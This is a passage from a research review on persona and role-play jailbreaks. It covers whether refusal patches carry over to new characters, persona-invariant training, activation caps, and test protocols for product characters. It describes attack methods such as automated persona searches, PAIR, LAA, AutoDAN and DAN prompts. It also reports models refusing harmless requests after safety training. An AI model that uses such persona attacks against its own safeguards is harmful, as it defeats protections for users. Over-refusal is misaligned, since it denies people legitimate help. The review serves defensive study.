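| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Trained with harmless examples too |
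|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, harm removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Light rewrite | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Fuller rewrite | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals were most common for requests worded like the training data and became rarer as the wording grew less similar, though the model still refused nearly half of the least similar requests.

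None of these prompts contained a persona. If personas work the same way, training on Silas would cause the most false refusals in harmless conversations with Silas, and fewer in those with characters described differently.

Xue and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless requests by adding harmless examples that shared the harmful requests' wording. With about 22,000 general instructions, the Llama model refused 57.2% of ordinary user questions and 99.1% of requests for database queries. With 248 matched examples instead, it refused 21.1% and 5.4%. Protection weakened slightly, as the attack success rate (ASR) on three collections of harmful requests rose from 0–1.4% to 2.1–8.0%. They counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so these rates are approximate. For a role-play patch, the equivalent would be harmless requests to Silas, each with a helpful answer in character.

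### What unscrupulous characters have in common inside a model

A model could carry refusals from Silas to a smuggler only if it represented something the two have in common. Some evidence suggests that models represent such shared traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that the researchers call a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it is most active on those meant to change the model's understanding of who the assistant is.

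*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related behaviour in models fine-tuned to have a particular character. These models produced usable malicious content when a request was framed with a persona that suited the character. The researchers think such prompts activate the model's learned representation of the character.

These results suggest that models have a general idea of a bad character that refusal training could use. They don't show that training on one persona would use it, because the model could instead learn to refuse the persona's name, a simpler cue that fits the same examples. A refusal tied to the general idea would also give little protection against a persona with a respectable job.

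A repair that measures distance from the normal assistant might avoid that last problem. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a conversation in which researchers told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker engaged in insider trading. The model's internal activity moved far from its usual range as an assistant, and ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back. When the researchers capped this movement, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The cap isn't specific to brokers, so in principle it could work on any persona that pushes the model away from its default character, though one conversation is weak evidence for that.

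*Beyond Refusal Patterns* trains the model to have one safe character of its own, the opposite of separating refusals from character. Most of the training questions come from three personality and values questionnaires, which supply 300, 60 and 249 questions. The researchers chose these because people with different characters answer them differently, so the answers reveal something about the role, whereas answers to factual questions would reveal almost nothing. They add only a small number of jailbreak prompts with refusals. They report that the trained models cope better with unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than models given standard refusal training. This is encouraging for new personas, but the result doesn't separate them from other unfamiliar jailbreaks.

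### The closest published experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model to refuse harmful requests under one named persona and then measured its refusals under others, so all the evidence is indirect. Qin and colleagues tested characters left out of training, but attacks using those characters rarely worked even before the patch.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with the most similar design, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They studied a less obvious way of giving a model a persona, in which the prompt lists biographical facts, such as a birthplace and a diet, that are each harmless alone. With enough facts, the model begins to answer as that person and takes on the person's views.

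Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model only on facts about Hitler. The 200 training examples taught it to answer a question that followed these facts the same way it answered the question alone. They then tested 44 personas, 43 of them new. Twenty-four were tyrants or fictional villains, and 20 were harmless figures such as Marie Curie. The model answered two questions about its identity and two about its values, three times each. A judge decided whether it had adopted the persona and scored its values from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

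The researchers compared four kinds of consistency training, which differ in what the model has to keep the same. These are the results with 32 facts in the prompt.

| What training kept the same | Harmful personas adopted | Score, harmful personas | Harmless personas adopted | Score, harmless personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| The answer | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
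| Which words the model attends to | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Activity within layers | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Activity passed between layers | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

The effect of training on answers for Hitler carried over completely to the 43 new personas. Training on Gandhi had exactly the same effect, so the model can't have learned anything specific to Hitler, or even to villains. It apparently learned not to adopt any persona from a list of facts. This is broader than any of the four possibilities in the first table, and it would be a problem for a games company whose players want to talk to historical figures such as Marie Curie.

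The carry-over may also be less general than it looks. Gautam and colleagues drew the training questions from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions, so each question appeared about ten times on average in the 200 training examples. The model could have memorised its usual answers to the four test questions, which would produce a perfect score for all 44 personas.

Changing the format was enough to defeat the training. Gautam and colleagues say that none of their methods stopped an attack that put the facts after the question. The experiment also included no harmful requests, so a model that declines to call itself Stalin might still explain how to make a weapon when playing a smuggler.

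### Training the model to ignore the persona

The best evidence on new personas comes from *Disentangling Intent from Role*, published in May 2026. The researchers start from what they call the structural separation hypothesis, which describes how an ideally safe model would behave. For any persona p and any harmful request q,

π(safe answer | p, q) ≈ π(safe answer | q)

where π is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. In words, adding a persona to a harmful request should leave the chance of a safe answer almost unchanged. The persona can still affect the style.

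Their training aims to reduce the mutual information between persona and answer, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other once the request is fixed. Calculating it directly would mean averaging over every possible persona. The researchers avoid this by comparing the model's answers with a reference distribution ρ that doesn't depend on the persona. If I is the mutual information and m is the model's average distribution over personas, then for each request

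average of KL(π(· | p, q) ‖ ρ) = I + KL(m ‖ ρ)

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is never negative. The average on the left is therefore at least as large as I, so pushing it towards zero also pushes I towards zero.

The natural choice for ρ is the model's response to the plain request, which is usually a refusal. The consistency loss is

L_PIC = average of KL(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q))

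This is consistency training applied to personas, with the response to the plain request as the fixed target. The researchers reversed the order of the two distributions used in the derivation because the original order tends to make the model settle on a single safe answer. As a result, the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their loss.

The full method adds this loss to preference training and to supervised training on harmless requests, which is meant to prevent over-refusal.

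### Where the training and test personas came from

The training personas came from an automated search against Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It began with 35 character descriptions and ran for 40 generations. In each generation, another model merged or rewrote the more promising descriptions, and the search tested the new ones on harmful requests. The search scored each description on its own successes and those of its descendants, so it kept returning to families of descriptions that worked. From all the personas produced, the researchers kept 100 short, varied ones that had each succeeded at least 60% of the time.

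The preference data included 10,000 pairs that each matched a harmful answer, obtained with one of these 100 personas, to a safe alternative. Another 10,000 pairs had no persona. The supervised data were 15,000 harmless examples. For a third of them, a model rewrote the answers in the voice of a random persona, so that the trained model wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

The researchers built the test personas from a different source, the personality types on the website 16Personalities, and developed them with the older search method from Zhang and colleagues against a third model, Qwen3-Max. None appeared in training, so this is a held-out test. The following table gives the average ASR with these personas over seven collections of harmful prompts, and the average refusal rate on five collections of harmless requests.

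| Training | ASR, Qwen | ASR, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Supervised training | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Full method without the consistency loss | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

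The full method cut the ASR on new personas by a factor of 11 on Qwen and nearly 6 on Llama. Other kinds of defence did worse on Qwen. Having the model check its own answers left the ASR at 21.7%, and two other methods left it at about 34%.

The rows for preference training and supervised training are hard to interpret because the appendices describe the training data only for the full method, so it's unclear whether either baseline was trained on personas. The 44.7% for preference training on Qwen shows either that ordinary safety training doesn't carry over well to personas, if it used only plain requests, or that refusals learned on 100 personas carried over poorly to others, if it used the persona pairs. The supervised baseline probably included refusals of harmful requests, since training on harmless examples alone would be unlikely to reduce the ASR so much.

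Without the consistency loss, the method still lowered the ASR by 50.2 points on Qwen and 23.0 on Llama, compared with 54.7 and 25.0 for the full method. Most of the protection therefore came from training on examples, and much less from the loss that expresses the hypothesis. Adding that loss nearly halved the remaining ASR on Qwen and also reduced over-refusal. On Llama, it lowered the ASR by two points, but two thirds of that benefit came from one of the seven collections, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

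### How close the trained models came to independence

The hypothesis can be checked by comparing each trained model's ASR with and without the test personas. The paper reports both for three collections.

| Harmful prompts | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, new personas | Llama, no persona | Llama, new personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
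| DAN | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

After training, adding a persona no longer helped the attacker on HarmBench, as the hypothesis requires. On WildGuardTest, the attack success rate was low in every case but still three to four times as high with a persona as without one, so the models' refusals were less independent of the persona there.

The DAN collection gave the weakest results on both models. It consists of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered, many of them role-play, so the "no persona" columns already include jailbreaks, and adding a test persona put one jailbreak inside another. Llama resisted the old prompts well by themselves, but adding a new persona quadrupled their success rate. As with the combinations of techniques described earlier, a patch can handle two attacks separately and do worse when they are combined. These rates are less certain than the others,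 because the paper doesn't mention adding questions to the DAN prompts, and some may have contained no specific harmful request.

### Harmless requests and role-play

The full method made both models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1%, far below the 19.7% for supervised training. Llama refused 17.9% of harmless requests, more than with either baseline, although the researchers write that the method avoids heavy over-refusal there too. The method had little effect on general ability. Qwen's average on a set of standard tests fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, but much of that drop also occurred with the two baselines. Llama's average hardly changed.

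The trained models could still play characters. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing test, the largest drop in any of the three summary scores for either model was from 2.69 to 2.63, in how consistently Llama kept to a character. In an example from the paper, Qwen plays a chaotic trickster and refuses a harmful request while keeping a little of the trickster's manner.

Neither test gives a harmless request to a model playing an unscrupulous character. The over-refusal prompts had no personas, and CharacterEval scores how well a model plays a character, not whether it would help a user with a recipe while playing a trickster. The results therefore provide almost no data for the harmless half of the first table.

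The models probably didn't learn to recognize names, because Zhang and colleagues removed the names and backgrounds from the 35 descriptions that the search started with. They also can't have relied much on phrases from particular training personas, since the test personas came from a different source.

However, every persona prompt in training and testing used the same template, an instruction to answer according to the assigned persona followed by the persona and the question, each labelled. A model that had become more cautious whenever it saw this template would score well on the test but might fail against a persona introduced in another way. The harmless examples written in a persona's voice should have made this less likely, but only a test with a new template could rule it out.

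The two main remaining possibilities are that the models learned to recognise harm despite the persona and that they learned to be wary of disreputable characters. The lower ASR on plain requests supports the first, since those requests contain no character. But half of the preference pairs had no persona either, so the models could have learned both.

The paper also gives no results for training on fewer than 100 personas, and a developer who has just received a report about Silas has only one.

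### A new search against the patched models

The method is meant to run in rounds, in which the attacker searches for personas that break the current model, the developer trains on them, and the attacker searches again. The paper doesn't report how many rounds the researchers ran or any search against the trained models. The test personas were new to the trained models, but they were a fixed set developed against a different model.

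A search aimed at the model itself finds stronger attacks. In the published scores, personas developed against the untrained models average 74.7% on Qwen and 61.0% on Llama over the same seven collections, while the test personas averaged 60.1% and 30.2%. The Llama test therefore used an attack about half as strong as one the researchers could already produce.

The low rates after training therefore show that the patch carried over to personas written without knowledge of it. An attacker who can query the patched model might succeed more often, and the difference can be large, as Zhang and colleagues' search showed on GPT-4o.

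Repeating the search on the trained models would take little compute, since each search takes about five hours on four consumer graphics cards, according to the appendices. The untrained models would serve as a control, because the same search is known to succeed against both of them. If 40 generations failed to find a persona that worked on the trained models, that would be good evidence of protection. If the search succeeded, the personas it found would show what the training had missed. For instance, if they were all respectable professionals, that would suggest the models had learned to refuse villainous personas in particular.

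### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out what a model learns from a single persona, a researcher could train it on Silas and then vary the name, the description and the request separately. The tests of role-play wrappers by Chowdhury and colleagues, which covered every combination of parts, provide a template. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Write a jailbreak prompt with a name and a description that don't depend on each other, so that either can change without making the prompt incoherent.
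2. Train the model to refuse harmful requests made to Silas.
3. Combine the old and new names with the old and new descriptions, which gives four personas.
4. Put harmful and matching harmless requests, none of them from the training data, to each persona.
5. Run all eight combinations on the untrained model as well.

The next table gives invented refusal rates for the untrained model and two patched models, one that learned to react to the persona's name and one that learned to recognise harm.

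| Name | Description | Request | Untrained | Learned the name | Learned the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Harmful | 20% | 97% | 96% |
| Old | New | Harmful | 22% | 93% | 94% |
| New | Old | Harmful | 21% | 25% | 95% |
| New | New | Harmful | 23% | 24% | 93% |
| Old | Old | Harmless | 2% | 91% | 4% |
| Old | New | Harmless | 2% | 88% | 3% |
| New | Old | Harmless | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| New | New | Harmless | 2% | 2% | 3% |

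A developer who tested only the original jailbreak would see the first row, where the worse patch scores 97% and the better one 96%. The difference between them shows in the third row, where changing only Silas's name returns the first patched model almost to its score before the patch.

Averaging separates the effects of the name and the description. For the model that learned the name, the average refusal rate on harmful requests is 95% with the old name and 24.5% with the new one, a difference of 70.5 percentage points. Changing the description makes a difference of only 2.5 points. For the model that learned the harm, changing the name makes a difference of one point, and changing the description makes a difference of two.

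The same method shows how much refusals depend on harm. Averaged over the four personas, the untrained model refuses harmful requests 19.75 points more often than harmless ones. The difference is 91 points for the model that learned the harm, but only 13.75 points for the model that learned the name. The patch made the model that learned the name refuse more often, but its refusals depend less on whether a request is harmful than they did before training.

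A model that had learned the wording of the old description would refuse in the four rows that use it, whatever the request. A model that had learned to avoid characters without limits would refuse in all eight rows if the new description were another villain. A model that refused every persona, like the one Gautam and colleagues trained, would also refuse in all eight. Adding two more descriptions, a harmless gardener and a threat analyst, would distinguish the last two models. A model that avoids only villains would answer harmless requests to the gardener and the analyst, and would probably answer harmful requests to the analyst too.

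In a test of new personas, the names need to sound about as sinister as the old one, because a villain's name alone had a large effect in Collu and colleagues' tests. The new descriptions need to work about as well as the old one on the unpatched model, or a weak persona's failure could be mistaken for the patch working. The tester should also judge whether answers are harmful, because a persona can remove refusals without producing much harmful content.

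In this experiment, the number of new personas matters more than the number of requests. If results under the same persona have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for prompts that share a template makes 100 requests under a single new persona equivalent to about nine independent requests. Five requests under each of 20 new personas are equivalent to about 71 independent requests.

It would be worth training at least two versions of the model, one only on refusals and the other also on helpful answers to harmless requests to Silas. In the second version's data, harm is the only one of the four cues that still predicts whether the model should refuse, because the name, the wording and the character appear with both refusals and helpful answers. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce false refusals, but nobody has tested whether it would also make refusals carry over better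 to new personas.

Repeating the experiment with one, ten and 100 training personas would show how many a developer needs to collect or generate before a patch protects against personas that were not in its training data. Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, since each training run in Gautam and colleagues' persona experiment took about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor.

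## Whether refusals hold when the model is given another character

When a company gives a model a character through the system prompt, like the games company's pirate in the first section, users' jailbreaks target that character. The model's developer has probably tested its patches mostly on the default assistant, which is also the character in which the model learned most of its refusals. A patch may therefore be weaker in the company's product than in the developer's tests.

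Fine-tuning a model to play a role can also make it less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that 95 models, each trained on a single role, became noticeably less safe, by an amount that depended on the character's traits.

### The same attack on different characters

A robustness test normally reports an attack success rate (ASR) for a model m under an attack a. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, add a third variable, the state s that earlier text has put the model in:

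ASR(m, a, s)

Most published tests use only the default system prompt. Park and colleagues kept the model and the attack the same and changed only the system prompt. They used five prompts from personality research, each describing someone who is very open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic. None of the prompts mentions safety.

Park and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families. They used three attacks, which were PAIR, also used by Wang and colleagues; LAA, which searches for effective text using the target model's next-word probabilities; and AutoDAN, which evolves variations of handwritten jailbreaks. They prepared each attack against the default assistant, then sent the same text to every character. The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, so each request counts for two percentage points.

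Without an attack, no character gave a harmful answer to any request, so testing with plain requests alone would have shown no difference between them. The conscientious character raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 58% under LAA, while the agreeable character lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 54% to 2% under AutoDAN.

At least one of the five characters raised the attack success rate (ASR) in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. That count overstates how widespread the problem is, because in nine of the 18 the largest rise among the five characters was only one or two requests. In seven of the 18, the largest rise was at least ten percentage points.

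The rise to 58% also depends on which requests are used. It appeared on the full AdvBench collection of 520 requests, but on two other collections LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B, whatever the character. Results for Llama-2-13B were more consistent, with the open character raising its ASR on all three collections and the agreeable one lowering it. The main tests used temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the differences between characters under LAA shrank, partly because the default assistant became easier to jailbreak.

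Park and colleagues then used LAA to test 15 job-like roles on the two Llama 2 models. They drew the roles at random from a filtered list of prompts that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The table shows the ASR for the default assistant and six of the roles.

| Character | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
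| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Frontend developer | 68% | 6% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

On the 13B model, the philosophy tutor role raised the ASR by 50 points, from seven successful requests to 32, which is a convincing increase. The performance engineer role lowered it by 10 points, from seven to two, but this was the lowest of 15 results and may be mostly luck. On the 7B model, all 15 roles raised the ASR, including the performance engineer, and the median was 60%.

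These models are small and mostly old, and Park and colleagues didn't compare patched models with unpatched ones, so we can't infer from their results how much protection a patch loses in a product today. The results do show that a low attack success rate for the default assistant is poor evidence about the same model in another role.

### Whether the prompt predicts the shift

Reading the prompts would not have been enough to predict these results. The philosophy tutor, whose prompt invites open-ended ethical discussion, had a high ASR on the 13B model, but the data analyst, whose job has little to do with ethics, did much more damage on the 7B model. Across all 15 roles, the two models' published rates have a correlation of about −0.1, so a role's effect on one model was almost no help in predicting its effect on the other, even though both are from the same family.

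A personality's effect also depended on the attack. The conscientious character that added 56 points to the model's attack success rate under LAA did not change its rate under AutoDAN, which stayed at 16%.

For a given model and attack, the meaning of a personality prompt gives some indication of how often the attack will succeed. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B under the LAA jailbreak. The average attack success rates ranked the five personalities in the same order as the original prompts had, from open (highest) to agreeable (lowest).

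But the paraphrases also had average ASRs between 6 and 17 points higher than the originals. The original agreeable prompt had an ASR of 6%, compared with 14% for the default assistant, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. A company that tested only one wording could conclude that its character made the model safer when most wordings of that character did not.

The model's internal activity predicts attack success better than the text does. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity just before the answer to predict whether an attack would succeed. On the personality prompts, the average prediction for each character had a correlation of 0.94 with its ASR. When they applied the classifier to the job-like roles, the correlation was 0.61, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation. The classifier could help to rank characters for testing, but it requires access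 to the model's internals and the attack prompts, and a tester who has both could simply run the attacks.

### A character that raises refusals

Some characters, such as the "Safety Monitor" in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, make a model safer. The Safety Monitor prompt describes a specialist in spotting dangerous requests and includes instructions to explain concerns, suggest safer alternatives and avoid unnecessary refusals.

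The rise in refusals on JailbreakBench mentioned earlier, from 53.2% to 70.9%, was measured on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from an empty system prompt. With Qwen's usual prompt, the model refused 55.7% of attacks, so the gain over normal use is about 15 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 79 attacks, so the full gain would be 14 extra refusals. A one-line version that only told the model it was a safety monitor produced about half that gain.

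The benefit depends on the model's existing safety training. In the paper, a matching persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 19.0% to 29.1% on Llama-3.1-8B but left Mistral-7B at 68.4%. Two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refused nothing with or without the persona. The researchers think this training had erased the models' refusals, so the persona had nothing to strengthen. A system prompt describing a character also does not always help. Qwen's refusal rate averaged 53.2% across all 12 personas in the study, the same as with an empty prompt.

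Expert personas also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 71.6% to 66.3% with detailed personas and to 68.0% with one-line versions. Those personas matched the subject of each question, so the safety monitor persona could affect accuracy differently. The safety tests measured refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the monitor also refused more harmless ones.

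To avoid the loss of accuracy, the researchers trained the personas' behaviour into a small add-on to the model, with a switch that turns it on only for requests where it should help. This kept Qwen's accuracy at 71.7% and raised its refusals to 62.0%, but left Llama's refusals unchanged.

It is easy to try adding a safety monitor's instructions to a tutor's or a game master's prompt, but the study tested the monitor alone, so it doesn't show that the benefit remains when the two are combined.

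### Measuring the default character

The cap that stopped Qwen 3 32B from answering harmful requests as an information broker relies on a measure of the model's default character. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers calculated this measure for Qwen, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. They averaged each model's internal activity over the answers that expressed each role, and separately over the default assistant's answers.

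The assistant axis is the difference between the default assistant's average activity and the average over all the roles. It closely matches the main way roles differ inside each model. Evaluators, analysts and consultants lie near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters near the other.

The researchers then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt describing a character likely to answer it. These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The researchers countered them with the cap. If h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the limit, the cap replaces h with

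h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If h · v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h unchanged. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical value and applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using the same kinds of tests they used to measure the results, so the method may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

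For a product with a character, the main drawback may be that the limit weakens the character by pulling the model back towards the assistant. None of the four tests measures how well the model plays a role. A company also can't apply the method to a closed model that runs on another firm's servers. The researchers didn't test any leading closed model or any model in a reasoning mode.

A character's distance from the assistant is only a rough measure of danger. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Being close to the assistant may not guarantee safety. Analysts were near the assistant's end in two of the three models, yet the data analyst role raised the ASR to 74% on Llama-2-7B. The second result came from a different model under a machine-optimised attack, so it doesn't contradict the first, but it gives companies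 a reason to test even characters that sound like an assistant.

Models can also change character without being told to. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. A companion product could therefore pass a test on its first message and fail later in the same conversation.

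### Keeping both the character and its limits

A games company can't solve the problem by making every character behave like the default assistant, because safety can conflict with good role-play. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this conflict to "risk coupling", in which a villainous character receives a risky request. Their method adjusts the balance between safety and role-play based on both the character and the request, so a villain can be less guarded when discussing the weather than when discussing explosives.

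Most such methods retrain the model, as *Disentangling Intent from Role* does with persona-invariant training. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, so its method can also be used with closed models. For each character, the method builds a store of general safety rules, instructions for how that character would refuse, and examples of good answers. It adds the relevant entries to the prompt each time a user sends a message.

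An attacking model helps build the store by writing requests that exploit the character's personality. A judge passes an answer only if it is safe and in character. When an answer fails, the system writes new rules from the failure and revises the answer until it passes, then saves it as an example. The attacker changes its strategy when an answer withstands an attack.

In one demonstration, a user asks for an undetectable poison. The musketeer D'Artagnan rejects poison as a coward's weapon. The film villain Freddy Krueger refuses mockingly and tells the user to use claws instead. His reply gives away nothing dangerous, but a company would have to decide whether it wants a character to recommend violence while refusing.

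The table shows the role-play score and the share of harmful requests refused, with and without the method.

| Model | Role-play score | Asked plainly | In a cipher | Disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 | 96.1% | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| Kimi-K2 with the method | 35.4 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 63.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with the method | 35.6 | 97.8% | 68.0% | 100.0% |

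Both models became better at playing their characters and at refusing, so the two aims don't have to conflict. On Kimi-K2, most of the improvement against jailbreaks came from the attacker. The average refusal rate for the two jailbreaks rose from 62.5% to 78.3% with the full method, but only to 66.1% without the attacker. The saved examples improved the role-play most.

The evidence is weakest on persona attacks, which matter most here. Liao and colleagues list a persona jailbreak called AIM among their tests but give no results for it. They also write that the method generalises to unseen characters but report no separate test of this. In a further experiment, the system refused 76 of 100 requests from the strongest attacker after 1,000 rounds of attack and defence, compared with 62 without the method, so an adaptive attacker who targets one character would still get past it fairly often.

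### Choosing which characters to test

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model for testing products. It tests a healthcare assistant, a support agent and a financial adviser, each with limits suited to its job, such as never diagnosing a patient or guaranteeing a return. An attacking model pressed each character for ten turns, changing tactics as it went. Claims of authority and emotional manipulation worked best. The scores themselves are less reliable because they depend partly on matching phrases, so the words "you have" can count as a diagnosis.

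A company about to release a product, or a developer checking a patch for many products, could choose and test characters as follows:

1. Collect the exact system prompts that will go into use, and include the default assistant for comparison. If the company has fine-tuned the model for a role, test the fine-tuned version.
2. If customers write their own characters, draw a random sample from the prompts they use. Suppose one character in ten seriously weakens the patch. A sample of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one such character, since 1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79, and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance.
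3. Add characters that earlier studies give reason to suspect, such as villains, charming rogues, creative writing coaches and emotional companions. Keep their results separate from the random sample, which is the only part that can estimate how common weak characters are.
4. Write several paraphrases of each important character's prompt, because a single wording can make a character look safer than it is.
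5. Run the same attacks on every character before and after the patch. Existing attack prompts are good enough for this first pass. When Park and colleagues prepared LAA separately for each character, it did no better overall than the version prepared for the default assistant.
6. Retest the characters with the highest ASRs on fresh requests, then let an adaptive attacker work on them directly, over conversations of ten turns or more.
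7. Give each character harmless requests that suit its job, and check the limits that apply only to that job.
8. Report the default assistant's ASR, the worst character's ASR and the number of characters tested. Park and colleagues propose a single score for how much the ASR varies between characters, but it can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B scored badly under LAA because some characters made it much safer than the default, and none of the five made it less safe.
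9. Repeat the test when the model, the patch or a character's system prompt changes.
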